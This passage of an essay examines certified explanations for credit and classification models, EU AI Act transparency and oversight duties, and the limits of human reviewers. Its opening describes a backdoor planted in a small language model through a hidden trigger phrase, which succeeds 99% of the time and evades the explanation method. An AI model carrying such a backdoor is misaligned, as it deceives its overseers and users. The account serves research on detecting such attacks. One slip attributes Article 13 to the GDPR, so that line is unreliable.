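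A test on a small language model had a similar result. Training it on messages with a hidden trigger phrase made the attack succeed 99% of the time, while coverage on clean messages stayed at 88% to 90%. The explanation profile did not reveal the trigger either, because the researchers computed it on messages without the phrase. They report this as a limit of the method.

The explanation certificate also does not measure whether an explanation is true. A linear model's weights describe it perfectly even if it was trained on only 300 messages, but $S$ is high in that case because training on more data would have changed the reasons for its decisions. A high $S$ is useful to an officer, who should be wary of reasons that depend on which past applicants happened to be in the training data. But if the reference model used the postcode, a new model that uses it in the same way gets a perfect score.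 Certifiers would therefore also need a guarantee of faithfulness, and someone would have to judge whether the reasons in the reference profile are acceptable.

Shakhovska and colleagues decide when to pass cases to a person by combining the two kinds of signal with a measure of how unusual the new data are. Their monitor needs no outcome data, so it would suit a bank that waits years to see who repays. When the system answered only the 70% of Telegram messages with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. The error rate among the other 30% must then have been about 43%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers. Those are good cases to take away from the model, but a person may find them just as hard.

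### What the rules require

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the loan officer's model would fall under the Act's strictest requirements. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

Three articles matter most for explanations. The first, Article 13 of the GDPR, concerns the bank's information about the system. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

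Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must provide the system in such a way that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- correctly interpret its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
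- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The third article, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. There are exceptions, including where other EU law already provides such a right. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But the Council of the EU notes in a document on the proposal that this chapter contains the definition of high-risk systems, which implies that the right cannot apply until the chapter takes effect.

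None of these articles requires a formal guarantee or mentions proofs, a minimum fidelity or an acceptable error rate, although Rao recommends that regulators set such limits. Their wording would allow a bank to give its officers a surrogate without one. I think a guarantee would still be useful evidence of compliance, because an officer cannot "correctly interpret" an output using an explanation that misdescribes the model. It would not be enough alone, since a true explanation with twelve features might be neither clear nor meaningful to an applicant.

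Lawyers seem to judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including Shapley scores and contrastive examples. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. Whether they thought an explanation complied with EU data protection law depended closely on whether it would help the applicant exercise her rights, for instance by contesting the decision. The study collected only nine questionnaires and six interviews and did not cover the AI Act. But it suggests that a bank could prove an explanation correct and still fail to satisfy a lawyer who wants to know how the applicant can challenge the decision.

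Access is another obstacle. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the developers of a hiring system. The system uses another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The company that builds the system is responsible for its compliance, but it may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the language model's developer. In such a case, proofs that require the model's weights are impossible unless that developer cooperates.

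Aviation has a longer history of certifying software before use. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers of the most critical software to test all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the code. This works when programmers write the rules, but a trained network learns its rules from data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no certification method for such software existed at the time. The European aviation regulator had just published its first guidance for the simplest applications, and ISO, the international standards body, was developing 22 AI standards.

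The review also describes an alternative from the US aviation regulator that helps show where a guaranteed explanation would fit. This alternative requires that the intended behaviour is right, that the system follows it under foreseeable conditions, and that any additional parts do not make the system unsafe. For example, a proof that a loan model always approves applicants with low debts and a long job history could support the second requirement, but it could not show that approving them is the right policy.

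Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, some medical decision-support programs do not count as medical devices if, among other conditions, they are meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not require a formal proof.

### Do the rules expect too much of people?

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret outputs correctly and resist relying on them too much, which many participants in the experiments on reviewers failed to do. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises Ben Green's objection that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms lack empirical support and may protect people only superficially. The post also cites researcher Madeleine Elish's concern that human overseers may be blamed for a system they barely control.

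Bauer points out that a system's output doesn't show how well people can oversee it, and that their ability to do so declines when the system works well. If a loan model is wrong once in 200 cases and an officer reviews 20 a day, she sees one error every two working weeks and gets little practice at spotting them. An inspector can check that the bank has appointed and trained her, but can't easily check whether she would notice the next error. In a study Bauer cites of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem, but the figure comes from other researchers.

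A guaranteed explanation addresses only part of this objection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on earlier work that lists four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions (she must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. A proof can add to her knowledge but does not help her meet the other three conditions.

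Their own workshops show that the task itself can be too hard for people. Computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. A bank could similarly send its officers the cases without a certified explanation and those where the surrogate and the model disagree.

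The main reply to the objection is that oversight need not depend on one person's vigilance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In the bank, the officer would correct single decisions as they happen. Analysts would look for patterns across thousands of decisions and have the model retrained if needed. Compliance staff would enforce the legal requirements. Guaranteed explanations seem most useful in the second and third layers, where people have time to run a verifier and check its proofs. The framework came from expert discussions, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective.

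Article 14 of the AI Act contains one organisational safeguard of this kind. Nobody may act on a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission's text allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each person accepts 40% of the wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 16%. But if the same explanation misleads them both, the second check adds little, so it may be better for the second person to decide without seeing the explanation.

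A bank could also test its officers by mixing invented applications with known errors into their work and counting how many of the errors they catch. This would give an inspector better evidence of the officers' ability than a training certificate. The test works well for errors in the file, such as a repaid loan that still counts as debt, but less well for mistakes in what the model has learned about lending, because the bank often does not know which of its denials are wrong.
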